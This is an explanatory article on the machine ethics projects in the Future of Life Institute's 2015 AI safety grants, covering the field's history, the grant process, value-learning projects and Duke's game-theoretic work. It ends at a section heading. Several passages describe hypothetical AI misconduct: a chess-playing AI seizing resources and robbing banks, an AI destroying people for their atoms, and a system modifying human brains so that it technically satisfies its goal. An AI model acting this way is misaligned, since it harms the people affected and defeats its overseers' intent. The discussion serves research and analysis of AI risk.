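# Machine ethics projects in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety grants

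## Machine ethics and AI safety before 2015

Machine ethics is research on making machines take moral considerations into account when they decide or advise. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems, including very capable ones, from causing serious unintended harm. Alignment is the part of AI safety that deals with making a system pursue what people intend or value. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, ran a grant competition for AI safety, and several of the winning projects were in machine ethics. This was a slightly odd match at the time, because researchers in the two fields were mostly thinking about different kinds of machines and disagreed about how much there was to worry about.

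The boundary between the fields is unclear, however. Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, treats alignment and human control over AI as two problems within machine ethics. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, describe machine ethics as a fairly small area whose position relative to alignment is still not very precisely defined.

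### Machines that weigh moral considerations

Machine ethics took shape in 2005 and 2006, with a symposium and then a special issue of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, contributed to both. In *Machine Ethics*, they explain that the subject is ethics for machines rather than for the people who use them.

In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argued that machines need ethics of their own because of the way engineers build complex systems. Hundreds of people in different companies make the parts, and often nobody can predict how the whole system will act in a new situation. Colin Allen had driven from Texas to California and found his credit card blocked because a computer had flagged a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home. A phone call fixed the problem, but it would be far more serious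 if an automated medical system refused someone a life-saving operation.

The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, which he summarized in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, such as a credit card computer. An implicit ethical agent has acceptable behavior built in as automatic reactions, such as a cash machine that does not cheat its users. An explicit ethical agent has general principles or rules of conduct and fits them to the situation. A full ethical agent would be comparable to a human making moral decisions.

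The Andersons aimed for explicit agents. Their main reason was that a machine with principles can justify what it does and apply them to cases its designers never thought of. They did not think such a machine had to be conscious or have free will. Allen and colleagues also set both issues aside and asked only how to get machines to act as if they were moral agents.

The Andersons' most developed example comes from medicine. A competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, and the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The worker has duties to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. Each is what the philosopher W. D. Ross called a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Allen and colleagues compared such duties to soft constraints, which a system can satisfy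 to different degrees, unlike hard constraints, which it either meets or breaks.

Ross's theory has a gap, though. It offers no procedure for cases where the duties conflict, so the Andersons had a program learn one:

- Each option gets a score from −2 to +2 on each duty, where a negative number means that the option violates the duty.
- The program subtracts one option's scores from the other's.
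- It then looks for thresholds in those differences that put the right option ahead.

On this scale the dilemma has only 18 possible cases. The Andersons gave the program four of them, and the rule it found produced the accepted answer in the other 14. Under the rule, the worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting the refusal would either violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree or severely violate the duty to do good.

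They put this rule into two programs, MedEthEx, which advises a human user, and EthEl, which acts by itself. EthEl reminds a patient to take medicine and works out when a refusal is serious enough to notify an overseer. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the most harm that could follow from missing it and how many hours that harm would take to occur, and does the same for the benefit. The scores change as the hours pass, until the rule favors a reminder or a call to the overseer.

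The result is neat but very small. The "accepted" answers came from one book's discussion of similar cases, and the Andersons assumed that other bioethicists would agree with it.

### Very capable systems with the wrong goal

AI safety researchers were concerned with machines that did not exist yet. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about intellects that greatly outperform people at nearly everything. The problem was how to keep such a system from doing enormous harm that nobody, including its owners, intended.

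The worry applies even if the machine is not malicious. Müller (2016), in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, retells an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro about a machine whose only goal is to win at chess. More resources would help it win, so even this harmless goal gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit devoted to this problem, similarly argued that an AI could destroy people without hating them, because it could use their atoms for something else.

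Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, thought the problem lay in the goal an AI system is given. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, he was less worried about "spooky emergent consciousness" than about a system simply being good at making decisions. A human designer presumably writes the system's utility function, which specifies numerically what it should achieve, and that function may not match what people value.

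By comparison, EthEl involves a care robot that must choose between two options its designers listed in advance when a patient refuses to take a pill. The robot may bully the patient or let the patient come to harm, and both risks are well understood. The hard part is weighing one duty against another.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how a far more capable system could fail even with a goal that sounds kind, such as satisfying people's preferences as fully as possible. The system might modify people's brains so that they have desires that are very easy to satisfy, which would technically meet the goal. A better procedure for weighing duties in a list of known options would not prevent this, because nobody would have listed brain modification as an option to rule out.

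Some machine ethicists dismissed scenarios in which robots turn against humans. Allen and colleagues wrote that advanced robots would not enslave or exterminate us, and that the benefits of autonomous machines would most likely outweigh the drawbacks. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) explained the disagreement in *Machine ethics and superintelligence*. They argued that machine ethicists typically assume an agent that is more autonomous than current machines but less so than humans, that people improve gradually, and that lives in a human society. Those assumptions make the problem much simpler and suit the near future well, but they may not hold for a machine with human-level abilities or better.

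### Moral theories and three designs

Anyone who wants to put ethics into a machine has to decide which ethics to use. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) describes the three traditions that researchers usually draw on. Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes. Deontologists judge it by whether it respects the duties and rights that apply. Virtue ethicists consider whether the agent acts and thinks in line with moral qualities such as courage or justice.

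Another question was how to build ethics into a machine. Allen began by asking whether a computer could compute the theories of Immanuel Kant or Jeremy Bentham, he told an interviewer for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010). He and Wendell Wallach, of Yale's bioethics center, later called this the top-down approach. *Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) presented it alongside bottom-up and hybrid approaches, and Wallach and Allen used all three in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. Their goal in the book was what they called functional morality, which, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, requires only that a machine regulate its behavior in light of the harms it may cause or the duties it may neglect.

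**Top-down design** means giving a machine explicit moral principles and having it apply them. The Andersons' early program Jeremy, which has Bentham's first name, is a pure case. For every person an action affects, it multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (from −2 to 2) by its duration and its probability, and then adds up the results:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

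The action with the highest total is the right one. In an invented example, waking a patient for a pill will certainly cause mild annoyance for a tenth of a day, which scores −1 × 0.1 × 1 = −0.1. Letting the patient sleep carries a 30% chance of a day of bad pain, which scores −2 × 1 × 0.3 = −0.6. So the program recommends waking the patient. The sum leaves out the patient's right to refuse, and neglect of rights is a standard complaint against this kind of theory. The weakness Allen and colleagues stressed is that no machine can add up all of an action's consequences, because they go on more or less forever.

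**Bottom-up design** means having a machine learn moral behavior from examples, judgments or experience. The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die, each with a motive and a consequence, and it gave plausible verdicts on cases it had not seen. But a network like this cannot give reasons for its verdicts, and it can be oversensitive to the particular cases it was trained on. Allen and colleagues had a broader doubt about bottom-up design, because childhood, the obvious model for moral learning, does not reliably produce moral adults.

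**Hybrid design** combines explicit principles with learned judgments or behavior. MedEthEx fits this description because the Andersons supplied the duties and the program learned how to balance them. The labels are loose, however, and *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) classes the Andersons' health care robot as bottom-up because it infers its rule from examples. The weakness of hybrid design is that someone still has to choose the duties, score each case and find experts who agree on the answers. That was possible for one medical dilemma with 18 cases, but it is much less clear that the same simple scores could capture dilemmas in other areas of life. Researchers developed hybrids much further only after 2015.

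Two other bodies of theory deal with what to do when many people are involved, which none of the above settles. Game theory studies situations in which the result of each participant's choice depends on what the others choose, as when two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. Social choice theory studies rules, such as voting rules, that combine many people's preferences or judgments into one decision. A machine that learns its morals from a crowd needs such a rule, even if its designers don't think of it that way. In 2005 Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki in effect proposed majority rule when they suggested that household robots take guidance from statistics on opinions and behavior across the web.

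### Brundage's objection

In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), Miles Brundage directly challenged machine ethics as a route to safety. He accepted that it might make good behavior more likely in some situations, but argued that it could not guarantee good behavior because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any agent and the complexity of the world. He also argued that solving every technical problem in machine ethics would not be enough to make AI turn out well for society.

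There may be no correct ethical theory to program. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the view that every moral theory proposed so far would have undesirable consequences if a superintelligent machine put it into practice. The Andersons partly conceded this. They held that a machine's ethics could be no more complete than the ethical theory people accept, so its designers should leave room for updates. Cave and colleagues note that predicting the effects of an action in a complex social situation may be intractable. In that case, even a flawless moral reasoner with perfect information could reach an unacceptable conclusion. A machine with sound principles can also fail to detect a person in front of it.

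Cave and colleagues suggest that most machine ethicists would grant the point about guarantees and defend the more modest claim that gradual progress can make machines' decisions better than they would otherwise be. They note that a factory system that must shut down whenever a person walks in needs good sensors and one fixed rule, not moral reasoning. A hospital robot is different, they argue, because ethicists cannot write a complete rule for trading a patient's health against the patient's autonomy, and designers cannot list every situation in advance. If people are going to use such robots anyway, some capacity to weigh these considerations looks better than none.

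The modest reply, that machine ethics can make machines somewhat more likely to behave well, is a good one for care robots. Still, as Cave and colleagues also note, a small systematic mistake becomes serious when a manufacturer copies it into machines around the world. The reply is much weaker for the systems that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky. A somewhat better chance of good behavior is useful when people can notice and correct mistakes, but the fear about superintelligence was that they might not get the chance. The reply also does not address Brundage's claim about society. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that automation could transfer more and more wealth and power to the owners of AGI, which could presumably happen even if every machine treated every person it met impeccably.

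Some AI safety researchers were moving toward problems that machine ethicists would have recognized. Sotala and Yampolskiy rated value learning, in which a system learns what people value, among the most promising long-term approaches. In a comment on the website Edge, Russell called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" and sketched how a machine might achieve this. It would start with very broad assumptions about what those values could be, and it would avoid risk. Before doing anything serious, it would talk with people at length and study their history and literature to learn what they want. Because people want different things, such a machine would also need a way to handle their disagreements.

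## The 2015 grant round and the machine ethics projects it chose

Russell helped organize the conference that led to the grants. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held it in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015, with money from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and FLI. The organizing committee also included Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at the University of Padua who would soon lead one of the two main machine ethics projects, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. No journalists attended, and nobody could repeat a participant's remarks without permission.

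The 79 participants included both machine ethicists and people worried about superintelligence. Bostrom spoke and Yudkowsky was a panelist in a session on whether AI might rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. James Moor, who had distinguished the four kinds of ethical agent, and Wendell Wallach, co-author of *Moral Machines*, also attended. The program, in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), puts ethics and law together on the last morning. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who works on moral judgment, was one of three speakers, but most of the questions for that session were about legislation and liability.

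FLI then published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,600 people had signed it by the end of the year, including the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. A longer document, published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), listed research that the signatories might want to see. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was FLI's president, and Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

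Elon Musk, who had spoken at the conference, pledged $10 million on January 15. In the announcement, which Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* reproduced, Musk cited the letter as his reason, saying he agreed with the leading AI researchers who considered safety important. According to CSER (2015), a Cambridge center that studies existential risk, most of the money was for technical research on AI and the rest was for related work in economics, law, ethics and policy. Applications opened on January 22, as Galef (2015) announced in FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter*.

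### How machine ethics qualified

FLI's request for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), offered about $6 million in this first round for projects of up to three years. Every project had to aim at making AI more robust or more beneficial, rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if its abilities came to greatly exceed current ones. Such research could address advanced future AI directly, or a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be an important first step toward a long-term solution.

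The call listed machine ethics as an example topic under law and ethics, along with liability, autonomous weapons and privacy. FLI's example was a driverless car that must trade off a small probability of injuring someone against the near-certainty of a large material cost. FLI also asked whether national standards should cover such trade-offs.

This is an ethical question as well as an engineering one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that swerving will certainly do $20,000 of damage, and that not swerving carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring a pedestrian. If the car just compares expected costs, it should swerve only if an injury counts as at least as bad as $200 million of damage ($20,000 ÷ 0.0001). Somebody has to decide how much damage is as bad as an injury, or decide that the car shouldn't make that comparison.

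Like the Andersons' medication reminder, the car has to weigh two known options. Solving such a problem is less obviously a first step toward controlling a system far more capable than people, and Russell and colleagues had doubts about this. They put machine ethics among their short-term priorities, but in the long-term part of the document they wrote that specifying preferences explicitly across broad domains "in the style of near-future machine ethics" might not be practical.

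Russell and colleagues used the law as their example. Nobody knows how to write a utility function that covers an entire body of law. Even a literal version would work badly, because legislators assume that the people applying laws will do so flexibly, case by case, and already share the values behind them. Since a machine might not share those values, Russell and colleagues recommended research on systems that learn values while operating.

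The document that got machine ethics onto FLI's list also contained a reason to doubt that machine ethics would help in the long run. The doubt applies most strongly to top-down design, and less to projects whose systems learn part of the moral content from people. The Duke and Padua proposals both included some learning.

FLI also wanted to pay for work that other funders would not. It wrote that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a bad candidate for the National Science Foundation or a corporate laboratory, and vice versa. In its FAQ for applicants, *An International Request for Proposals*, it warned that it would not fund existing research programs that researchers had merely recast to fit the theme. In machine ethics, recast work was hard to tell apart from new work. Rossi's team, for instance, proposed to adapt existing tools for reasoning about preferences and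 constraints, but using them for ethical principles in joint decisions by people and machines was a real change of purpose.

### From nearly 300 applications to 37 awards

Applicants for project grants first submitted a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short draft budget and a CV by March 1. Nearly 300 applied. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), they asked for $105 million in total, more than 17 times what FLI planned to spend. By March 30 the reviewers had picked out roughly the strongest quarter, and FLI invited those applicants to submit full proposals, according to *AI grant results* (2015).

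Full proposals of up to 15 pages were due on May 17. Outside experts reviewed them confidentially, and a panel met in late June to rank them and settle the budgets. The main standard was expected positive impact per dollar, which included scientific merit, the chance and importance of success, and the team's qualifications. On July 1, Tegmark (2015) announced 37 winning teams in *And the winners are…*. They made up about one in eight of the original applicants and about half of those who reached the second stage.

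By then, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker created by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, had joined as a second funder. It had read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones. In about May, it told FLI that it planned to give at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the June panel and settled there on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal that the panel considered among the strongest.

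Open Philanthropy's contribution also let FLI get around a condition on Musk's donation, which had to go out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. FLI would have had difficulty spending all of it if it funded any one-year or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction, and many applicants agreed to spread their work over a longer period. Adrian Weller of Cambridge, one of the machine ethics winners, had asked for a single year.

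FLI pressed applicants to keep budgets small. It had expected project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000. In its FAQ, it set no maximum but warned that an inappropriately high budget could make a proposal uncompetitive. On the advice of the first-round reviewers, it then told the finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to win. Ten of the 32 project grants were below that figure, and the largest was $342,727.

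Open Philanthropy thought that FLI had explained this badly. A long proposal for a modest sum was not very attractive, and several applicants considered withdrawing. Some with strong proposals from leading institutions did withdraw between the two stages. Open Philanthropy suspected that the budget pressure was part of the reason, and that this helped explain why deep learning, the method behind much of the progress in AI at the time, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. It did not get to ask the people who had withdrawn, so both points are informed guesses.

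The winners and the organizers overlapped a good deal. At least 14 of the 37 lead researchers had been at the Puerto Rico conference, though attendance was evidently not required, since Vincent Conitzer, the computer scientist who led the Duke project, is not on the list of participants. Russell and Rossi, who won the largest and second-largest project grants, were on FLI's scientific advisory board. FLI's call included no rule about applications from its own advisers, and because FLI kept the outside reviewers anonymous, nobody else can check who judged whom. Open Philanthropy, which co-funded the round, saw the proposals and the written panel reports. It found that the panel had consistently decided on quality, without unduly favoring either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety field. Its account is useful, although it comes from a co-funder. The field was also so small that a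 round without FLI's advisers and the conference attendees would have been strange.

### Why the totals differ

FLI has given different figures for the size of the round. It announced plans to award "about $7 million" in *$11M AI safety research program launched*, but gave the figure as $7.1 million in its annual report and $6.5 million on a later summary page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

The larger figures probably describe the money available. Musk's share of this round had a cap of $6 million, and adding Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 gives $7,186,000. (The $11 million in the headline is presumably Musk's whole $10 million plus the same contribution. FLI kept back the remaining $4 million for whichever areas turned out to be most promising.)

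The individual grants in the annual report add up to less, $6,704,830. These are recommended amounts, because FLI only advised a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which made the grants. Renewal each year depended on a progress report, and FLI warned applicants that its committee would probably end some grants early and reduce others. The $6.5 million may therefore be what researchers eventually received, but this is a guess. The share that went to machine ethics is about the same with either total.

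### The machine ethics grants

Four of the 37 projects fit a narrow definition of machine ethics, in which the aim is to make machines themselves respect moral considerations. The two main ones are Conitzer's *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence* and Rossi's *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*.

Daniel Weld's *Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning* was about software that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Such software has no representation of harm, so it cannot distinguish good side effects from bad ones. Weller's *Investigation of Self-Policing AI Agents* is a less obvious machine ethics project. Weller acknowledged that we don't know which moral system is best for humans, let alone for superintelligent machines, and proposed to study AI agents that watch other AI agents and report bad behavior.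 This is closer to law enforcement than to moral reasoning, but it seems fair to count it because the agents would be policing ethical values.

A broad definition of machine ethics adds three more projects. In *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning*, Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the survey of responses to catastrophic AGI risk, proposed to find out whether deep learning could acquire moral concepts, which he defined as the concepts people use to define their values. Michael Wooldridge's *Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research* was about researchers' conduct and took codes in medicine as its model. Wallach's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines* paid for meetings, and FLI listed it under conferences and education.

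| Lead researcher | Institution | Amount | Aim | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer | Duke University | $200,000 | Build morally relevant features, such as rights, roles and promises, into an AI system | Narrow |
| Francesca Rossi | University of Padua | $275,000 | Put safety constraints and ethical principles into decisions that people and machines make together | Narrow |
| Daniel Weld | University of Washington | $200,000 | Give planning software social norms that it will not knowingly violate | Narrow |
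| Adrian Weller | University of Cambridge | $50,000 | Study AI agents that police other AI agents | Narrow |
| Kaj Sotala | Theiss Research | $20,000 | Test whether AI can learn moral concepts as people do | Broad |
| Michael Wooldridge | University of Oxford | $125,000 | Begin a code of ethics for AI researchers | Broad |
| Wendell Wallach | Yale University | $180,000 | Hold three workshops for experts from fields that rarely talk to each other | Broad |

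The four narrow grants total $725,000, about 11% of the round, whether the round was $6.5 million or the $6.7 million given in the annual report. All seven grants total $1,050,000, or about 16%. FLI recommended more than that, $1.5 million, for a single policy research center under Bostrom.

Before it saw any applications, FLI had expected to spend very roughly half of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on education and 15% on law, ethics and economics combined. On a budget of $6 million, that last share is $900,000. The four narrow grants would have used up most of it, leaving little for law and economics. But FLI had not fixed the split in advance, and projects like Weld's could equally count as computer science.

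The grants brought the projects little attention. FLI's announcement highlighted eight of the 37 projects, but none of the seven in the table. In the same announcement, Rossi praised the program for filling a gap in international funding. Open Philanthropy later reviewed the round and named the directions it found especially promising, though with low confidence, including transparency, robustness to changes of context, and forecasting. It also saw a use for early work on how AI systems might learn what humans value, but did not mention building moral principles into machines.

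### How the value-learning grants differed

The value-learning projects that Open Philanthropy had in mind were those of Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano. Their goal, a machine that acts in ways people would approve of, was close to that of the machine ethicists. But they studied how a machine could work out what people want, while the machine ethicists, Conitzer in particular, studied which moral factors a machine should consider and how much each should count.

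Russell received $342,727 for *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*. The project started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone act and infers the preferences that would explain the behavior. Russell's team wanted to turn this into a cooperative game between a human and a machine. One difficulty is that people fail at things they care about. As the team noted, our failure to cure cancer is no evidence that we don't mind it, and a machine that reasons better than we do would have to allow for our limits. The "moral metareasoning" of the title was mostly about how long a machine should deliberate before it acts.

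Evans, at Oxford, received $227,212 for *Inferring Human Values*, which addressed a related problem. Standard algorithms for inferring preferences assume that people always choose the action that best satisfies their preferences. But people procrastinate, act on impulse and plan routes less well than Google Maps, and an algorithm that ignores these weaknesses will wrongly treat them as preferences.

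Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, received $50,000 for *Counterfactual Human Oversight*. In this design, the system does what a human operator would have chosen if the operator had been involved. This might be as safe as human control without requiring a person to approve every decision. But the system could do harm if it wrongly predicted the operator's choice, and in some domains the operator could not judge the options without help.

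A hypothetical case shows how the projects differ. A woman has promised to visit her father in the hospital, but she stays at home. A standard preference-learning algorithm would infer that she prefers to be at home. Evans wanted an algorithm that could account for the possibility that she was putting off something she really wanted to do. Christiano's system would try to predict what she would tell it to do if asked. Conitzer's team was interested in her promise and her family relationship, which are both on its list of morally relevant features and count even if she truly does not want to go.

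With value learning, nobody needs to write the list, so designers cannot leave out a feature that turns out to matter. But what people want can be wrong. Even if a machine correctly learns that the woman wants to break her promise, that doesn't determine whether it should help her make up an excuse, or what it should do when her father wants something else. Conitzer and Rossi both planned to use methods from game theory, social choice theory and constraint reasoning to address such conflicts between moral considerations or between the members of a group.

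Russell, Evans and Christiano received a total of $619,939, about 9% of the round. FLI recommended slightly more for the four narrow machine ethics projects than for these three, although Russell and colleagues had argued that learning values was the more plausible route for powerful systems. The comparison is rough because other winners also touched on human values. Percy Liang of Stanford, for example, worried that a driverless car could pass its tests without understanding the values behind the behavior its designers want.

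Both approaches also involved learning from humans. Conitzer's team at Duke planned to draw its list of moral features from philosophy and from surveys of people, using machine learning to find out which factors affect their moral judgments. Russell and Evans started instead from what people do. The Duke team thought people's moral judgments often have serious flaws, such as partiality and overlooking relevant factors, and it hoped people would notice their own mistakes by comparing their judgments with the machine's.

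## The Duke project's first designs, 2015–2018: game theory and learned moral judgments

The Duke team needed a machine that made moral judgments before people could compare their own judgments with it. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues described two ways to build one. They could extend game theory so that its solutions take morality into account, or collect people's moral judgments and train a program to predict them. The five authors included the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg. The five-page paper appeared in a conference track for "blue sky" ideas, and much of it describes planned work.

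### A general method in place of ad hoc rules

Much of AI research rests on a general theory of choice, in which an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Because the theory is general, researchers can immediately use a better planning algorithm in many applications. Conitzer and colleagues saw nothing comparable for moral decisions. Each application seemed to need its own ad hoc rules, whether it was a driverless car that could not avoid a crash or software that matched kidney donors with patients, which became the team's working example. The researchers thought such rules might work in these domains, but that in the long run an AI agent would need a framework that covered a much wider range of situations.

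Maximizing good consequences would not be enough, because most people consider it immoral to take a healthy patient's organs to save two or even five others. Philosophers and psychologists explain such judgments by distinguishing between doing harm and allowing it, or by pointing to intentions, rights, roles and general rules such as "Don't kill". The Duke team wanted to turn these factors into a theory that would specify which particular actions are wrong, precisely enough for a computer and presumably in quantitative terms.

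According to *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (Kumar, 2016), Conitzer thought that rogue AI would not be a viable threat for a long time, and the team was instead working on the hard moral choices that people make every day. In the terms of FLI's call for proposals, making these choices was a near-term problem that might turn out to be a first step.

The most natural way to state a moral dilemma is in ordinary language, but AI systems of the time could not understand language well enough. The team therefore needed an abstract way to represent dilemmas, and this choice determined which moral considerations each design could take into account. (Language models have since made it possible to give a machine a dilemma as plain text.)

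### Game theory and betrayal

Game theorists often draw a situation as a tree. Each branching point is a choice by one of the players, and each end point lists what every player gets. A solution concept is a rule for choosing which play of the game counts as its solution. The standard ones assume that each player cares only about their own utility.

In slides from January 2017, Conitzer and colleagues used a small parking game to show how selfishness can leave both players worse off. The first driver can wait, which is worth 3 to her and 0 to the second driver, or she can move aside. If she moves aside, he can pass, which gives her 4 and him 1, or steal her spot, which gives her 0 and him 3. Backward induction, the usual method for solving such a game, starts from the last choice and works toward the first. A selfish second driver would steal the spot, because 3 is more than 1. The first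 driver foresees this and waits, so they get 3 and 0 instead of the 4 and 1 they would get if she moved aside and he passed.

The trust game, which economists use in experiments, has the same structure. Player 1 receives, say, $100 and may give any part of it back to the experimenter, who triples that part and hands it to player 2. Player 2 may then return any part of what he has received to player 1. If player 1 gives $50, player 2 receives $150, and if he then returns $75, she ends with $125. To fit the game into a diagram, Conitzer and colleagues let player 1 give only multiples of $50 and player 2 return only multiples of $100. This leaves seven outcomes:

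| Player 1 gives | Player 2 returns | Player 1 ends with | Player 2 ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | – | $100 | $0 |
| $50 | $0 | $50 | $150 |
| $50 | $100 | $150 | $50 |
| $100 | $0 | $0 | $300 |
| $100 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| $100 | $200 | $200 | $100 |
| $100 | $300 | $300 | $0 |

A selfish player 2 returns nothing, however much he receives. Player 1 therefore loses whatever she gives, so she keeps her $100. The solution is (100, 0), although the two could have had $300 between them.

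Real people generally give money in both roles. Researchers often explain such departures from theory by saying that people cannot do a full game-theoretic analysis in their heads. Conitzer and colleagues doubted that this was the main reason, because the trust game is simple. They thought that many people feel it is wrong for player 2 to give nothing back, and that player 1 counts on this feeling.

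Game theory can easily accommodate altruism by including other people's welfare in a player's utility, but this does not work well for the trust game. If player 2 values each of player 1's dollars at 50 cents, returning a dollar costs him a dollar and gives him only 50 cents' worth of satisfaction, so he still returns nothing. If he valued her dollars more than his own, he would return everything. A more complex formula, such as one that penalizes unequal shares, could make him return part of the money, but it would still depend only on the final amounts. If the experimenter, rather than player 1, had decided to hand over the $100, player 2 would be choosing among the same four pairs of amounts, but he could keep everything without betraying anyone's trust.

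Conitzer and colleagues describe betrayal as an act that depends on what the other person did first. Player 1 knowingly enables player 2 either to benefit them both or to benefit himself even more while significantly hurting her, and he does the latter. To tell whether he owes her anything, one has to know what she risked, which means knowing how the game would otherwise have gone. The moral assessment and the solution of the game therefore have to be worked out together, so one cannot put the morality into the payoffs first and then solve the game as usual.

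In an interview with Futurism, which Kumar quotes, Conitzer said that this sense of owing someone for past actions was missing from the game theory literature. This slightly overstates the gap, since economists had been modeling fairness and reciprocity since the early 1990s. Conitzer had also worked on the problem himself seven years before the grant. In *An "ethical" game-theoretic solution concept for two-player perfect-information games*, Letchford, Conitzer and Jain (2008) proposed a concept that repeatedly solves the game and then changes the players' preferences based on the solution.

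As Conitzer and colleagues summarize the change, player 2 comes to want player 1 to receive at least what she could have received in the previous solution, unless this conflicts with his receiving at least as much as he would have received in it. On that summary, the simplified trust game should go as follows:

1. With selfish players, the solution is (100, 0).
2. Player 2 now wants player 1 to end with at least $100. If she gives $50, he has to return $100, which leads to (150, 50). If she gives $100, returning $100 is enough, which leads to (100, 200). Player 1 does best by giving $50, so the new solution is (150, 50).
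3. Player 2 now wants her to end with at least $150, as long as he gets at least $50. If she gives $100, he has to return $200, which leads to (200, 100). This is better for her than $150, so she gives everything.
4. Another round changes nothing, because (200, 100) is the only outcome that gives her at least $200 and him at least $100.

Both players end up better off than in the selfish solution. In the parking game, this takes only one change of preferences. The second driver wants the first to get a payoff of at least 3, so he passes, and she can safely move aside.

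However, the final split in the trust game depends heavily on the $100 steps. If player 2 could return any whole number of dollars, in the second round he would return exactly what player 1 had given and keep the rest. She would end with $100 whatever she did, so she would have no selfish reason to trust him. If she gave everything anyway, he would keep $200. Under this concept, player 2 must not leave her worse off for having trusted him, but he need not share the gains fairly.

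The concept also covers only two-player games with perfect information, in which both players can see the current state of play, as in chess but not poker. Conitzer and colleagues hoped to extend it to more players and hidden information, and to define concepts for other ethical concerns. By September 2016, according to Kumar, the team had defined a concept of acting ethically, outlined a proof that justified it from axioms, and designed an algorithm that seemed very effective at finding the solutions. The team was also building a website where people in different places could play variants of the trust game, so it could compare its concepts with how people play. The 2017 paper includes no results from such experiments.

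Those results might have been hard to interpret, since people could return money to avoid betraying anyone, to make the shares more equal or to do what they think is expected of them. Harvard University's *What Does the Trust Game Measure?* (2025) announces an article by Jason D'Cruz, a fellow at its ethics center, that challenges the standard interpretation of the game. Machines can also act trustingly without any moral solution concept. According to *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), language models trusted the other player about as much as people did in a one-shot trust game. But in a repeated game, only Claude matched people's initial trust without special instructions, and the models differed significantly from people in how they repaid trust.

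Other researchers have tried different ways to put morality into solution concepts. In *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, Istrate (2020) studied Kantian equilibria, in which players choose the action that would be best for each of them if everyone chose it. In a prisoner's dilemma, two such players cooperate and get 2 each, whereas selfish players get 1 each. But Istrate proved that when players can randomize, finding the best shared strategy is NP-hard even in symmetric two-player games, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. If two actions are equally good and the players choose different ones, both may do very badly. Kantian players ignore what the others are actually doing when they evaluate an action, so this approach does not capture betrayal either. Istrate also proposed narrower concepts that a computer can find efficiently.

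Players can sometimes reach the better outcome without any ethics, by giving up some of their options. Conitzer and colleagues also list these "disarmament games" among their projects. If the second driver could make it impossible for himself to steal the spot, the first driver could move aside without relying on the other's conscience. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) builds on this idea. It proves that deciding whether a game has a disarmament guaranteed to leave every player at least as well off is NP-complete, so this problem is also computationally hard in general.

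### What a game tree leaves out

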